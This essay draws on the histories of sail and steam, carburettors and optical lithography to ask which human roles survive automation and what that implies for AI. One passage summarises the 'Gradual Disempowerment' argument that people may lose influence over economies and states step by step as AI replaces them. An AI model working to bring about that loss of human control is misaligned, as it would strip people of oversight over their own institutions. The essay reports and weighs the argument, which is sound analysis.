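# Which Human Roles Survive Automation: Evidence from Older Technologies and What It Implies for AI

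## What it means for a human role to survive automation

Automation means that a machine takes over a task people used to do, or cuts the time they need for it. Most jobs consist of many tasks, so a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest to people. Economists and historians of technology have long asked how much human work remains after automation. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question more pressing, because AI can take over thinking as well as manual work.

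One reason to expect some human work to last is that old tools seldom vanish. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, claimed on American public radio that no technology has ever gone extinct worldwide. In NPR's *Tools Never Die Waddaya Mean Never* (2011), the journalist Robert Krulwich tries to refute him. Krulwich checked carbon paper, engine parts for steam-powered cars and six pages of farm tools from an 1895 mail-order catalogue, and found that somebody still made every item. Listeners then suggested other candidates. According to Kelly, in *Technologies Don't Go Extinct*, Krulwich picked three: the corvus, a spiked bridge that Roman crews dropped onto enemy ships; the ferrite memory cores of early computers; and radium suppositories. Kelly answered with modern gangplanks, ferrite cores for other uses and radioactive devices for rectal therapy, and Krulwich conceded.

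The concession is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kelly's rule counts a technology as surviving if a single person anywhere on Earth still makes it. Kelly also allowed that it might be "a game of semantics" whether a gangplank and a corvus are the same technology. He cites the historian David Edgerton in support, but Edgerton's account is more mixed. Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, shows that people keep using old things beside new ones, sometimes in growing amounts. The world consumed more coal in 2000 than in 1900, for example. But he also writes that technologies disappear, and that some of them come back, as cable television did in the 1980s after declining in the 1950s.

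Occupations have a similar record. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced the 271 detailed occupations of the 1950 United States census forward to 2010. He found only one, the lift operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. Others disappeared because demand fell, as with boarding-house keepers, or because their technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Bessen attributes this to machines taking over some tasks in many jobs but almost never all the tasks in one. He accepted that AI might take over all the tasks in a job in future, and his count cannot show what would happen if it did. His method also counts an occupation as surviving even if it has lost most of its workers.

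### Incumbents, rivals and niches

An incumbent technology is the established way of doing a job when a rival way appears. Sail was the incumbent when steamships arrived in the 1820s. Human work can also be an incumbent, as translators' work was when translation software came onto the market.

A technology is a substitute for workers if it lowers demand for their labor, and a complement if it raises that demand. The same technology can be a substitute for some workers and a complement for others. Bessen gives the example of desktop publishing in the 1980s. Before then, designers sent their page drawings to typesetters, who pasted up the pages and redid them after every round of revisions. The new software let designers compose and revise the pages themselves, so employment of typesetters fell and employment of graphic designers rose.

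Even where a substitute wins most of the market, the incumbent may keep a niche, which is a part of the market or a set of tasks in which people still prefer the old way. The incumbent must also meet the upkeep threshold, the least value that a worker, animal or machine must produce to be worth keeping. A horse may still be able to pull a cart, but once that work is worth less than the cost of feed and stabling, the owner has no economic reason to keep the horse.

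Competition from a new technology may also spur improvement in the incumbent. In *Inventing the Ship* (1935), the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan thought it paradoxical but logical that the sailing ship flourished just as steam was replacing it, and he gave the steamer part of the credit. W. H. Ward named this idea "the sailing ship effect" in a 1967 article, and held that sailing ships improved more in the fifty years after the steamship appeared than in the previous three hundred. The term now covers any incumbent technology. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2021), in *The “sailing-ship effect” as a technological principle*, define it as people intentionally seeking improvements to an incumbent technology as a competing one emerges.

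Filatrella and De Liso (2019), in *Predicting one type of technological motion?*, model the effect as a contest between two firms, one with the old technology and one with the new. In the version they simulate, each firm's market share equals its own technology's performance divided by the sum of the two performances, so both firms have a reason to spend on research. If a firm spends an amount R, performance rises by

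R × γ × exp(−M / (M − P)),

where P is present performance, M is the highest performance that physical limits allow, and γ is the efficiency with which research money turns into better performance. Far below the limit the exponential term is about 0.37. Near the limit it falls towards zero, and further spending buys almost nothing. The new technology starts out worse but usually has the higher limit. In the authors' illustration it overtakes the old one either way, but if the incumbent firm responds, the overtaking comes later and at a higher level of performance. The model assumes that a firm without a rival spends nothing on research. The incumbent's progress therefore follows from the threat by construction, and only the historical record can settle whether real firms behave this way.

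In *Old technology responses to new technology threats*, Adner and Snow (2010) distinguish two ways a firm can respond when a new technology threatens its old one. A firm that races improves the old technology's performance to fight off the new one. A firm that retreats accepts the rise of the new technology and moves the old one to uses where it still has an advantage. Makers of electric typewriters raced against the word processor by building machines that could check spelling and erase whole lines. Adner and Snow argue in *A new Strategy for old Technologies* that such efforts usually only postpone the old technology's end.

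Hospital pagers show how an old technology can survive in a niche. *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies* (Klein, 2009), citing a conference paper by Adner and Snow, reports that one-way pagers were still popular in hospitals because their low-powered signals work better around complex medical equipment and interfere with it less. When pagers were the usual way to reach someone on the move, their makers had little reason to treat hospitals as a separate market. Adner and Snow argue more broadly that a new technology can reveal differences among customers that the old one's dominance had hidden, and that some of those differences are large enough to sustain the old technology.

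Retreat means giving up most of the market, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *A new look at older technologies* points out that Adner and Snow recommend it only to some firms in some circumstances. Furr and Snow, in *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies*, add hybrids, which combine the old technology with the new. All three responses have rough counterparts in working life. A translator might try to outdo the software, move to literary work where clients still want a human translator, or correct the software's drafts.

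### Human judgement and human oversight

Human judgement is one of two kinds of work often proposed as a lasting human niche alongside AI. It means deciding what to aim for, what counts as success and what to do when rules give no answer. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) separate judgement from prediction and treat it as the effort of working out the payoff in each situation that might arise. For a couple planning an outdoor wedding, a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain is a prediction, while working out how bad a soaked wedding would be, compared with the price of a marquee, is judgement.

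Agrawal and his co-authors find that prediction and judgement are complements, so better prediction makes judgement more valuable, as long as judgement is not too difficult. The result is less reassuring in complex settings with many possible situations, where they find that the effect on judgement depends heavily on whether better prediction makes it possible to automate the decision itself.

Human oversight is a person's duty to monitor an automated system, check its output, and correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (INNOQ, *Article 14*). Paragraph 4 adds that overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely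 too heavily on a machine's output (European Commission, *Article 14*).

A person can have one of these functions without the other. An overseer may check thousands of outputs against a standard someone else chose, and a company board may set a system's aims without looking at its output. A legal duty of oversight can also preserve a job without ensuring that the person in it catches errors or changes decisions.

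### Four measures of survival

"Survive" can refer to whether a role still exists, how many people fill it, how much of the work they do, or how much say they have over outcomes. The same job can rate very differently on these four measures.

A hypothetical insurance company has 200 claims assessors, who settle 50,000 claims a year. The company installs an AI system, keeps two of the assessors and asks them to look at 500 claims. They can record an objection, but the company pays whatever the system calculated.

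| Measure | Before the AI system | After the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the role | Yes | Yes |
| Number of people in it | 200 | 2 |
| Share of the work | All 50,000 claims | 500 claims, or 1 per cent |
| Say over outcomes | Assessors decide every payment | Assessors decide no payment |

The company could truthfully tell its customers that it still employs human assessors. By every measure except existence, the role has all but gone.

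The measures can also move in opposite directions. Bessen reports that machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. Automation made cloth cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that the remaining 2 per cent of the labour per yard employed more weavers than before. If demand for cloth had been less responsive to price, the same machines would have cut the number of weavers. Say over outcomes can also differ from the share of the work. If the two assessors at the insurance company could veto the rules that the system applies to all 50,000 claims, they would have a great deal of say while handling one claim in a hundred.

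In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a much wider claim about AI and this last measure. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces people in them, the authors expect people to lose influence over all three in small steps, without any sudden takeover, until the loss may be impossible to reverse.

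### How people differ from technologies

Ships, pagers and typewriters are imperfect stand-ins for people because people, unlike technologies, have a say in decisions about their own work. The economist Wassily Leontief passed over this in 1983, when he predicted that the role of human labour would shrink as that of horses had. In their 2015 essay *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee answered him by listing differences between people and horses. People can own capital, so they can draw an income from machines that replace their labour. They can vote for laws that restrict a technology or share out its proceeds, and they can revolt. As customers, they also have some wants that only other people can satisfy, such as the encouragement of a coach or the company in a favourite bar.

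The essay's example of combining ownership with voting is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil revenues. Alaskans approved the fund by a margin of two to one, and in 2014 the dividend was $1,884, which is too little to live on. Brynjolfsson and McAfee concede that ownership is very unequal, and cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing. Owning capital therefore protects humanity as a whole far better than it protects a typesetter with no savings. Votes are more equal, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would heed citizens as much if most taxes came from AI profits instead of people's work.

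A person, unlike a printing press, can also move to other work when a role disappears. Some typesetters, for example, could learn to use the design software. A count of surviving roles therefore doesn't show whether the people who lost theirs found other work.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee based another part of their case on what machines could not yet do. In 2015 they wrote that people had better common sense, could set goals and work out how to reach them, and came up with more useful new ideas in most fields. They expected these advantages, along with human dexterity, to keep machines from taking over human labour for at least a decade, and they were right. But their list is now badly out of date, because by the end of 2026 AI systems can plan and finish software projects that would take an experienced programmer a day or longer, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable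 to prove for generations. They still make mistakes, and their developers cannot yet reliably ensure that they behave as intended. Even so, a role that depends on machines being unable to do the work is now much less likely to last than one that depends on law, ownership or a customer's wish to deal with a person.

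## How sailing ships kept some trades after steam

Steamers were working rivers and coasts in the 1820s, but commercial sailing ships still brought grain from Australia to Europe in the late 1940s. Steamships made up 12 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage in 1860, 46 per cent in 1890 and 76 per cent in 1910 (Chin, Juhn and Thompson, 2004, *Technical Change and the Wage Structure During the Second Industrial Revolution*). The tonnage of sailing ships nevertheless kept growing until 1880. Graham (1956), in *The Ascendancy of the Sailing Ship, 1850-1885*, dated the great days of sail to 1880–1885, more than forty years after the first ships crossed the Atlantic entirely under steam.

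### The retreat of sail, route by route

Early ocean steamers had trouble carrying enough fuel. The *Savannah*, which crossed the Atlantic with an auxiliary engine, spent 26 of its 29 days at sea under sail. In 1838 three British companies sent ships across under steam alone, and one ship reached port only after burning its cabin furniture, a spare mast and half its decking. Chin and colleagues report that none of the three companies succeeded financially.

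Steam did better on short voyages and where customers, such as passengers and senders of mail, would pay for speed. Cheap bulk goods moved to steam later, and last on the longest voyages. In *Ocean Freight Rates and Productivity, 1740–1913*, Harley (1988) found that British freight rates fell only modestly before 1850, then rapidly as metal steamships came into use. The table shows roughly when steam could compete with sail for bulk cargo on different routes.

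| Approximate date | Voyage to or from Britain | Distance in miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1855 | Northern Europe | 500 |
| 1865 | Mediterranean (fruit and cotton) | Up to 3,000 |
| 1870 | North Atlantic (grain) | 3,000 |
| 1870 | Bombay | 6,200 by the Suez Canal, 11,500 round the Cape |
| 1875 | New Orleans (cotton) | 5,000 |
| 1880 | Calcutta | 8,200 by the canal, 11,500 round the Cape |
| 1895 | West coast of America (grain and ore) | 13,500 to San Francisco |

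Bombay comes early in the table because the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, nearly halved the distance for steamers and was unsuitable for sailing ships. Even so, sailing ships made up about a third of the tonnage arriving in Britain from Bombay and Sind throughout the 1870s. Sailing ships kept the San Francisco trade much longer. In a 1901 article reproduced by Maritime History of the Great Lakes, Captain William G. Goodman called San Francisco one of the last ports to be affected by competition from steamers. By then, large steamers were arriving there without cargo and accepting about the same charter rates as sailing ships.

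Port access and the volume of trade mattered as well as distance. Hamburg's sailing ships kept some of the Brazilian trade because steamers did not call at the smaller northern ports, and because a sandbar restricted access to Porto Alegre. For steamers to take over a trade, it also had to be large enough to fill them regularly. As a rule of thumb for Hamburg, once a route kept twenty or thirty sailing ships busy, three to five steamers could serve it more profitably.

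### Why long voyages favoured sail

A steamer's coal took up space that could have held paying cargo. A steamer built in 1855 needed about 40 per cent of its cargo space for the coal to cross the Atlantic, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890*, which draws on W. J. Bernstein's *A Splendid Exchange*. Stopping to refuel only partly solved this, because British coal was competitive in most of the world's ports until late in the century, so a steamer either carried its own coal from Britain or paid someone else to bring it.

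A simple formula shows how this protected sail on long voyages. Suppose that a steamer and a sailing ship have holds of the same size. The steamer costs v per mile to run, the sailing ship costs w per mile, and the coal for each mile takes up a fraction k of the steamer's hold. On a voyage of d miles, the steamer has a fraction 1 − kd of its hold left for cargo. Its cost per ton is therefore proportional to vd / (1 − kd), while the sailing ship's is proportional to wd. The two costs are equal at the break-even distance:

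d = (1 − v/w) / k.

For illustration, if the steamer costs 20 per cent less per mile than the sailing ship (v/w is 0.8) and coal for 3,000 miles fills 40 per cent of its hold, the break-even distance is 1,500 miles. On a 3,000-mile voyage, the steamer would cost a third more per ton than the sailing ship. An engine that burned half as much coal would double the break-even distance to 3,000 miles.

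Engines did improve by more than that. Marine engines burned about five pounds of coal per horsepower per hour in the late 1850s. By 1890, triple-expansion engines, which used the same steam in three stages, burned about 1.5 pounds. Holding v fixed in the formula understates the benefit, because a steamer that burns less coal also spends less on fuel. If halving coal use lowered v/w from 0.8 to 0.7, the break-even distance in the example would rise to 4,500 miles.

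The formula also leaves out refuelling, return cargoes, time in port and the extra that some customers paid for speed. It assumes that both ships travel the same distance, although canals shortened some steamer routes, and that coal use per mile is fixed, although a captain could reduce it by slowing down. With the coal figures in the example, a steamer would have no room for cargo on a 7,500-mile voyage. Estimates of actual costs rise much more gently with distance. In the mid-1850s, a steamer spent about £138 to carry a million tons of cargo one mile on a 500-mile voyage, £150 on a 3,000-mile voyage and £183 on a 10,000-mile voyage.

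By the early 1870s, steam cost about £100 per million ton-miles on a 1,000-mile voyage and £111 on a 5,000-mile one. Sail cost about £106, according to a model that Harley published in 1971 and *From Sail to Steam* (Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau, 2025) reproduces. At these costs, steam and sail broke even at about 3,000 miles, roughly the length of the North Atlantic grain route.

Other estimates differ, especially for the early years. *The Collier Problem* (Woods, 2024) gives a break-even distance of 2,500 nautical miles in 1850 and 8,600 in 1890. Its 1850 figure is five times the table's figure for 1855. The route evidence is a better guide to bulk cargo because it reflects which ships carried the goods.

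### How much faster steamers were

Speed made steamers cheaper as well as more convenient. A faster ship can make more voyages a year, which spreads its purchase price and its crew's wages over more cargo. To measure the difference, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues collected records of nearly 70,000 voyages that ended in Barcelona between 1795 and 1915. The records come from the newspaper *Diario de Barcelona*, sampled at five-year intervals. A typical entry gives the type of ship, its port of departure, its cargo, the captain's surname and the length of the voyage.

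The study compared sail and steam voyages from the same port, allowing for the year and month. Some versions also compared captains with the same surname, to allow for skills that might run in a family. Steamers took about 70 per cent less time. But owners decided where to use their steamers and may have chosen voyages where speed mattered most. That could make steam look more effective than it was.

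To deal with this problem, the authors used an instrument, a variable that affects the choice of ship but should not otherwise affect travel time. Their instrument combined the distance to the port of departure with the year. More efficient engines made steam practical on longer routes, and this improvement had nothing to do with conditions in Barcelona. They estimated the effect of steam using only the differences in its use that this pattern predicts. They found that steam reduced travel time by 61 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 53 to 68 per cent. This estimate covers 30,952 non-stop voyages from European ports between 1840 and 1915.

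The method would give the wrong answer if travel times on long and short routes changed differently for some other reason, such as sailing ships getting faster on the long routes. The authors found that sailing speeds into Barcelona hardly changed, which makes that error less likely. The study is a preliminary draft, and its measured distances do not yet account for prevailing winds.

The Barcelona records also show sailing ships losing longer routes to steamers. In 1860 nearly all the steamers from European ports had come about 500 kilometres, while sailing ships made many longer trips. By 1880 steamers were common on voyages of 2,000 to 4,000 kilometres. Between 1850 and 1915, steamers' share of voyages was highest for passengers and mail, and among the lowest for wheat and firewood.

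Contrary to a common belief about steam, travel times varied more for steamers than for sailing ships, relative to the average length of the voyage. This does not necessarily mean that merchants had to allow more days for delays. A steamer that takes three days, give or take one, varies more in relative terms than a sailing ship that takes ten days, give or take three, but its arrival is easier to plan for.

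Galofré-Vilà and colleagues calculate that a steamer travelling no faster than a sailing ship would have had total costs about 125 per cent higher, because its wages and capital costs would have been spread over far fewer voyages. The true increase would have been smaller, because they hold coal use constant and a slower steamer would have burned less. Speed also mattered in Harley's model for 1872, in which steam was cheaper than sail on a 1,000-mile voyage at six or seven knots but more expensive at five. On voyages of 5,000 miles or more, steam was more expensive at every speed.

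### Coal, nitrates and grain

By the late nineteenth century, sailing ships had kept mainly the very long routes for cheap bulk goods such as coal, grain, nitrates and guano (seabird droppings used as fertiliser). A delay of a few weeks cost the owners of these cargoes relatively little.

Some of the coal was fuel for steamships. Steamers needed coaling stations around the world, but for much of the century they burned too much coal to supply the distant ones economically, while sailing ships burned none. Woods examined Lloyd's records of 1,813 sailing ships lost between 1900 and 1904 with known cargoes. About a quarter were carrying coal, often to ports that the United States Navy listed as coaling stations. Lost ships may not be typical of the whole fleet, particularly since coal cargoes sometimes caught fire. Still, the figures suggest that steam complemented sail in this trade while replacing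 it in others. The demand for sailing ships to carry coal grew as steamers multiplied. It fell once steamers could deliver coal cheaply themselves, and fell further when ships changed to oil.

Owners in the Chilean nitrate trade were still investing in new sailing ships near the end of the nineteenth century. Ferdinand Laeisz of Hamburg, whose ships carried nitrates, put his first steel sailing ship into service in 1887. A four-masted ship followed in 1891 and the five-masted *Potosi* in 1895. Sailing ships were improving in these years, whether or not competition from steam was the reason.

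Elsewhere, sail lasted partly because the ships already existed. The vessel accounted for about a third of the cost of shipping, and an owner could not recover that money by leaving the ship idle. It made sense to keep an old ship working as long as freight payments covered wages, repairs and other running costs. Rates could fall about a third below the level that justified building a new ship before owners began to take old ones out of service, so a fleet could go on trading for decades after investors had stopped ordering new vessels.

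According to Woods, the decisive shift against sail on most remaining routes came in 1910–1915. The Panama Canal opened in 1914 and cut the voyage from New York to Coronel, in Chile, from 8,141 nautical miles to 4,821. Submarines sank many of the remaining Atlantic sailing ships during the First World War.

After the war the Finnish shipowner Gustaf Erikson bought large sailing ships cheaply, when few buyers wanted them. According to Shipping Wonders of the World, he was willing to work hard for smaller returns than most shipowners would accept. His fleet carried Australian grain, but the business was precarious. A ship often sailed 16,000 miles a year without cargo to collect the one annual load that kept it in service. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Last Grain Race* (1950) reports that in 1948 the *Passat* took 143 days to sail from South Australia to England round Cape Horn and the *Viking*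 took 146, partly because their crews were inexperienced.

### What happened to the sailors

Sailing ships kept some trades for a century, but this did not protect sailors' jobs to the same extent. Britain alone had about 130,000 merchant seamen in 1831, according to Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar. *Technical Change and the Demand for Skills during the Second Industrial Revolution* (Chin, Juhn and Thompson, 2005) examines how steam changed the work by comparing crews on 564 voyages by sailing ships and 111 by steamers, all registered in Atlantic Canada between 1891 and 1912.

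| Average voyage | Sailing ship | Steamship |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | 32 | 35 |
| Able seamen as a share of the crew | 70 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Engineers | 0 | 4 |
| Other engine-room workers | 0 | 12 |
| Able seamen's share of total wages | 60 per cent | 18 per cent |

The total crew was about the same size, but the number of able seamen fell from about 22 to 8. An able seaman was an experienced deckhand who had spent several years learning to find and handle the ropes that controlled the sails. Steamers still carried some sails, so this skill kept a little of its value, but sailmakers nearly disappeared. Steering, keeping watch, maintaining the ship and handling mooring lines carried over more fully, as did the work of masters and mates.

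An able seaman could not easily become an engineer, because engineers needed an apprenticeship or technical training and had to pass examinations. He could more easily become a fireman, who shovelled coal into the boilers, or a trimmer, who carried it to them. These jobs required little training and paid more than his own, but the engine room was dark, badly ventilated and extremely hot. The crew figures do not track individual sailors, so they cannot show how many made the change.

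Able seamen on steamers earned about a fifth more than those on sailing ships, even after Chin and colleagues allowed for differences between the men, ships and voyages. They think steamers probably hired more capable men because each man had to do a wider range of tasks, so an average sailor could not expect the same raise from moving to a steamer. Among those who stayed on sailing ships, wages fell for able seamen and sailmakers, whose skills were the hardest to transfer.

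Employment also depended on how many crew each ship needed. Between the early 1870s and 1890, the crew needed for a ship of a given size fell by about a fifth on sailing ships and by half on steamships. Growth in trade could offset some of these losses, so smaller crews alone do not show whether total employment at sea rose or fell.

Wooden shipyards in Maine and the Canadian Maritimes competed with British iron shipyards into the 1870s, partly because their workers had few other jobs to go to and accepted low wages. Shipyard wages in Maine were about the same in 1880 as in 1850, while wages elsewhere in the United States and in Britain rose by about half. Young adults gradually moved away.

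### Wind power on modern cargo ships

Some motor ships now use wind to save fuel. One device for this is the Flettner rotor, a tall spinning cylinder that produces thrust when wind blows across it. These ships still have engines, so they are hybrids, like the early ocean steamers with auxiliary sails.

Woods, of the Center for Post Carbon Logistics, argues that wind will become more useful as shipping gives up fossil fuels. Several proposed replacements hold less energy per unit of volume than oil, so a ship would need more space for fuel, which means a higher k in the break-even formula. He also proposes that wind-driven tankers deliver the new fuels, much as sailing ships once delivered coal.

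Modern wind propulsion is better described as a revival than as a survival, because large sailing ships lost their last regular ocean trades around the middle of the twentieth century and interest in wind returned during the oil crises of the 1970s. Modern designers are responding to the cost and environmental effects of fuel, and most of their equipment is new. A motor turns a Flettner rotor, so fitting one to a ship creates little work for able seamen skilled with ropes and sails.

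## Whether the threat of replacement improves the old technology

Sailing ships improved while steamers were taking over their trades, and W. H. Ward credited competition from steam, an explanation known as the sailing-ship effect. If he was right, a threatened technology or worker might keep a place by improving. But old technologies also improve for reasons unrelated to a rival, and scholars have argued for more than twenty years over whether competition from steam really caused the improvements in sailing ships.

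### The dispute over sailing ships

Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined sailing ships and the nineteenth-century alkali industry, which other writers had treated as model examples of the threat of replacement improving an old technology. He found the effect in neither case, and a shorter look at two more cases supported this finding. He concluded that the effect is probably rare if it happens at all, and that people who know the history only superficially tend to misread it. According to Sick, Nienaber and colleagues (2016), in *The legend about sailing ship effects*, he also doubted that firms would deliberately choose such a response, which seemed to him irrational.

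Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, combined statistics with a review of maritime history and found that merchant sailing ships modernised before steam was an effective competitor. If so, competition from steam cannot explain the change, though shipbuilders could have acted on a threat they saw coming. The competition is also hard to date, because steam became a serious rival on the Mediterranean fruit and cotton routes about thirty years before it did on the route to San Francisco.

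In 2021, De Liso and colleagues defended the sailing-ship effect by using detailed studies of several contests between old and new technologies to define it more precisely. Those studies could show that firms sometimes improve an old technology when a new one threatens it, but not that shipbuilders had. *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?* (2023), by De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, presented a new statistical analysis of the contest between sail and steam and concluded that the effect did occur there.

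A separate test shows how much such conclusions depend on the method. Damásio and Mendonça (2022), in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, used yearly figures for the British merchant fleet from 1865 to 1914. They divided the total tonnage of sailing ships by their number to get the average size, did the same for steamships, and calculated the yearly growth rate of each average. They also included British economic growth, since orders for ships rise and fall with the economy.

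They first used a standard linear test to check whether last year's growth in the size of steamships helped to predict this year's growth in the size of sailing ships, after accounting for sail's own past and the state of the economy. They then tested the reverse. They found no link in either direction. If no link existed, chance alone would produce results at least as strong as these about 47 per cent of the time in one direction and 61 per cent in the other.

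A linear test can miss some kinds of influence. For example, builders of sailing ships might have responded only when steamships were growing unusually fast. So Damásio and Mendonça sorted the years into five equal groups, from very slow growth to very fast, separately for sail, steam and the economy. They then estimated how the previous year's groups affected the chance that sail or steam would fall into each group in the current year. The past of steam had a statistically significant weight of 5.47 in the equation for sail, with a standard error of 1.96. The past of sail had a larger weight in the equation for steam, 7.07, but its standard error of 4.03 was too large for the result to be significant. They concluded that sail followed steam, but not the reverse.

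The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The weight from sail to steam is the larger of the two and fails the test only because the estimate is so imprecise, so sail may still have influenced steam. Fifty years of data also provide fewer than fifty pairs of consecutive years, or about two for each of the 25 combinations of groups. And a positive weight means only that steam's past helps to predict sail's present. Fast growth in steamships could have been followed by fast growth in sailing ships, as the sailing-ship effect requires, or by slow growth.

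Average tonnage is a weak measure of improvement. Damásio and Mendonça point out that both kinds of ship grew because of new hull materials and methods of framing, which builders could use for either. If builders adopted iron and steel for steamers first and for sailing ships a little later, growth in the size of steamers would predict growth in the size of sailing ships even if competition from steam had no effect on sailing ship design. Tonnage also misses improvements in speed or in the number of crew a ship needed. The huge steel sailing ships built around 1900 were hard to handle in storms, so greater size was not always an improvement.

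*Modeling insurgent-incumbent dynamics* (Damásio and Mendonça, 2018), an earlier paper by the same pair, applied this method to the years from 1814 to 1865. It found the reverse pattern, in which the past of sail helped to predict steam but not the other way round. This fits Mendonça's earlier finding that sail modernised without a push from steam. It fits poorly with Ward's account, because Ward's fifty years of exceptional improvement fell mostly in this period. If competition from steam did spur on the builders of sailing ships, it probably did so after the mid-1860s, when steamships were already competing on many sailing routes.

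### Effort, borrowing and sorting

Old technologies in many industries seem to get better shortly before they disappear. The management scholar Rita McGrath summarises Daniel Snow's January 2008 *Harvard Business Review* article on these "last gasps". His examples include hand typesetting, which improved as computerised typesetting arrived, and steel bicycle frames, which improved as aluminium frames arrived. The usual explanation is that worried managers invest urgently in the old technology, but Snow's research pointed to two other causes.

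Makers of an old technology can improve it by using parts and methods that engineers developed for the new one. The old technology's average performance also rises, even if the product stays the same, when customers first stop using it for the tasks it does worst.

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 sailing ships shows how strong sorting can be. Steamers take over the coastal trade first, then the medium-length routes, and nobody builds a new sailing ship or alters an old one.

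| | Coastal ships (100 tons each) | Medium-route ships (400 tons each) | Long-route ships (1,500 tons each) | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steam | 600 | 300 | 100 | 330 tons |
| After steam takes the coastal trade | 0 | 300 | 100 | 675 tons |
| After steam takes the medium routes | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,500 tons |

Suppose that nine-tenths of a fleet's sailing ships work short routes and average 200 tons, while the rest work long routes and average 1,500 tons. The average for the whole fleet is 330 tons. If steamers take over the short routes, the average sailing ship rises to 1,500 tons, even though no ship has grown. If the remaining owners then replace their ships with new ones that are 10 per cent larger, the average reaches 1,650 tons, five times the original figure, although ships on the long routes have grown by only a tenth. The British figures for 1865 to 1914 are also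 fleet averages, and steamers did take over short routes before long ones, so the loss of smaller ships may account for part of the growth that Damásio and Mendonça measured.

The same thing can happen with people. If an agency buys translation software and lets its weakest translators go, the average quality of its human translations will rise even if none of the remaining translators has improved. To avoid mistaking this for improvement, a historian can compare ships built for the same route in different decades, and the agency can compare the same translators' work before and after it bought the software.

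Sorting can also lead to real improvement. According to Snow, a firm that gives up some markets can concentrate on the rest and learn more about them. In that case, the old technology's average performance rises partly because the weaker markets are no longer counted and partly because the technology has actually improved in the markets that remain.

The carburettor is the best-studied example of an old technology improving under the threat of replacement. It mixes air with fuel before the engine burns it, and was standard on American cars from 1893 until fuel injection replaced it about a century later. Furr and Snow studied every carburettor maker between 1979 and 1992. The firms improved their products' performance by extending the old technology, building hybrids and retreating to niches.

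The carburettor's late burst of performance came partly from borrowing. In *Intergenerational Hybrids* (2015), Furr and Snow found that firms which built hybrids of the two technologies gained knowledge from fuel injection that improved their existing products, an effect they call "spillbacks". In *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* (2012), they also attribute the burst to firms' efforts to innovate, to move the product to other uses and to combine it with other technology. This gives deliberate action a larger role than Snow's 2008 article did and counts against Howells's view that firms are unlikely to respond in this way.

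An incumbent's prospects depend on which of these causes is at work. Firms that make real discoveries about the old technology may be able to keep improving it. Improvements borrowed from the new technology seldom put the old one ahead, because the new one already has them. Sorting raises the old technology's average performance only as it loses its weak uses, and the gains stop once those uses are gone.

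### Why optical lithography outlasted its rivals

Chipmakers use optical lithography to print circuits on silicon wafers. They coat a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist and shine light onto it through a patterned plate called a mask. Then they wash away part of the resist, which leaves a copy of the pattern for the next stages of manufacture. Finer patterns make faster chips. From 1977 onwards, experts confidently predicted that X-rays or beams of electrons, which have much shorter wavelengths than light, would soon replace optical machines. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

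Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry to find out why the predictions failed. They rested on a formula for the smallest feature that a machine can print:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA.

Here NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the resist and other process details. In the late 1970s, experts thought that k was about 1, the largest practical NA was 0.167, and the shortest practical wavelength was about 0.24 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). Dividing 0.24 by 0.167 gives a limit of about 1.44 microns.

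The figure of 0.167 looked like a fact of optics, but it depended partly on what chipmakers were used to. A larger lens prints finer features but leaves less room for error in positioning the wafer. That margin, the depth of focus, is

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / NA².

Chipmakers at the time wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. With k equal to 1, 0.5 / NA² must then equal 3 / NA, so NA cannot exceed 0.167. As chipmakers gained better control of their factories, they learned to work with a depth of focus no larger than the smallest feature. That raised the maximum NA to 0.5 and reduced the smallest feature to 0.48 microns, without a change in wavelength.

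Other advances helped. Machines with a different kind of lens came onto the market in 1978, and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon made breakthroughs in lens design in the 1980s. Better resists and tighter control of production reduced k to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. By 1994, experts had revised their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected another technology to take over the most advanced work within three or four years.

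Eight years later, Levinson (2002) made another forecast that proved wrong, in *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap*. He wrote that the industry was clearly approaching the physical limits of optical lithography, and he expected that, barring a significant invention, it would need a successor for the coming 45-nanometre generation of chips. Instead, in 2005 manufacturers introduced immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer and quickly took over the market. Extreme ultraviolet machines entered mass production only at the end of the 2010s.

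Optical lithography improved far beyond its supposed limits while rival technologies threatened to replace it. In Henderson's account, the threat played only a modest part in that improvement. Chipmakers wanted finer patterns whether or not X-ray lithography was coming, and much of the progress came from lens makers, resist makers and the chipmakers themselves.

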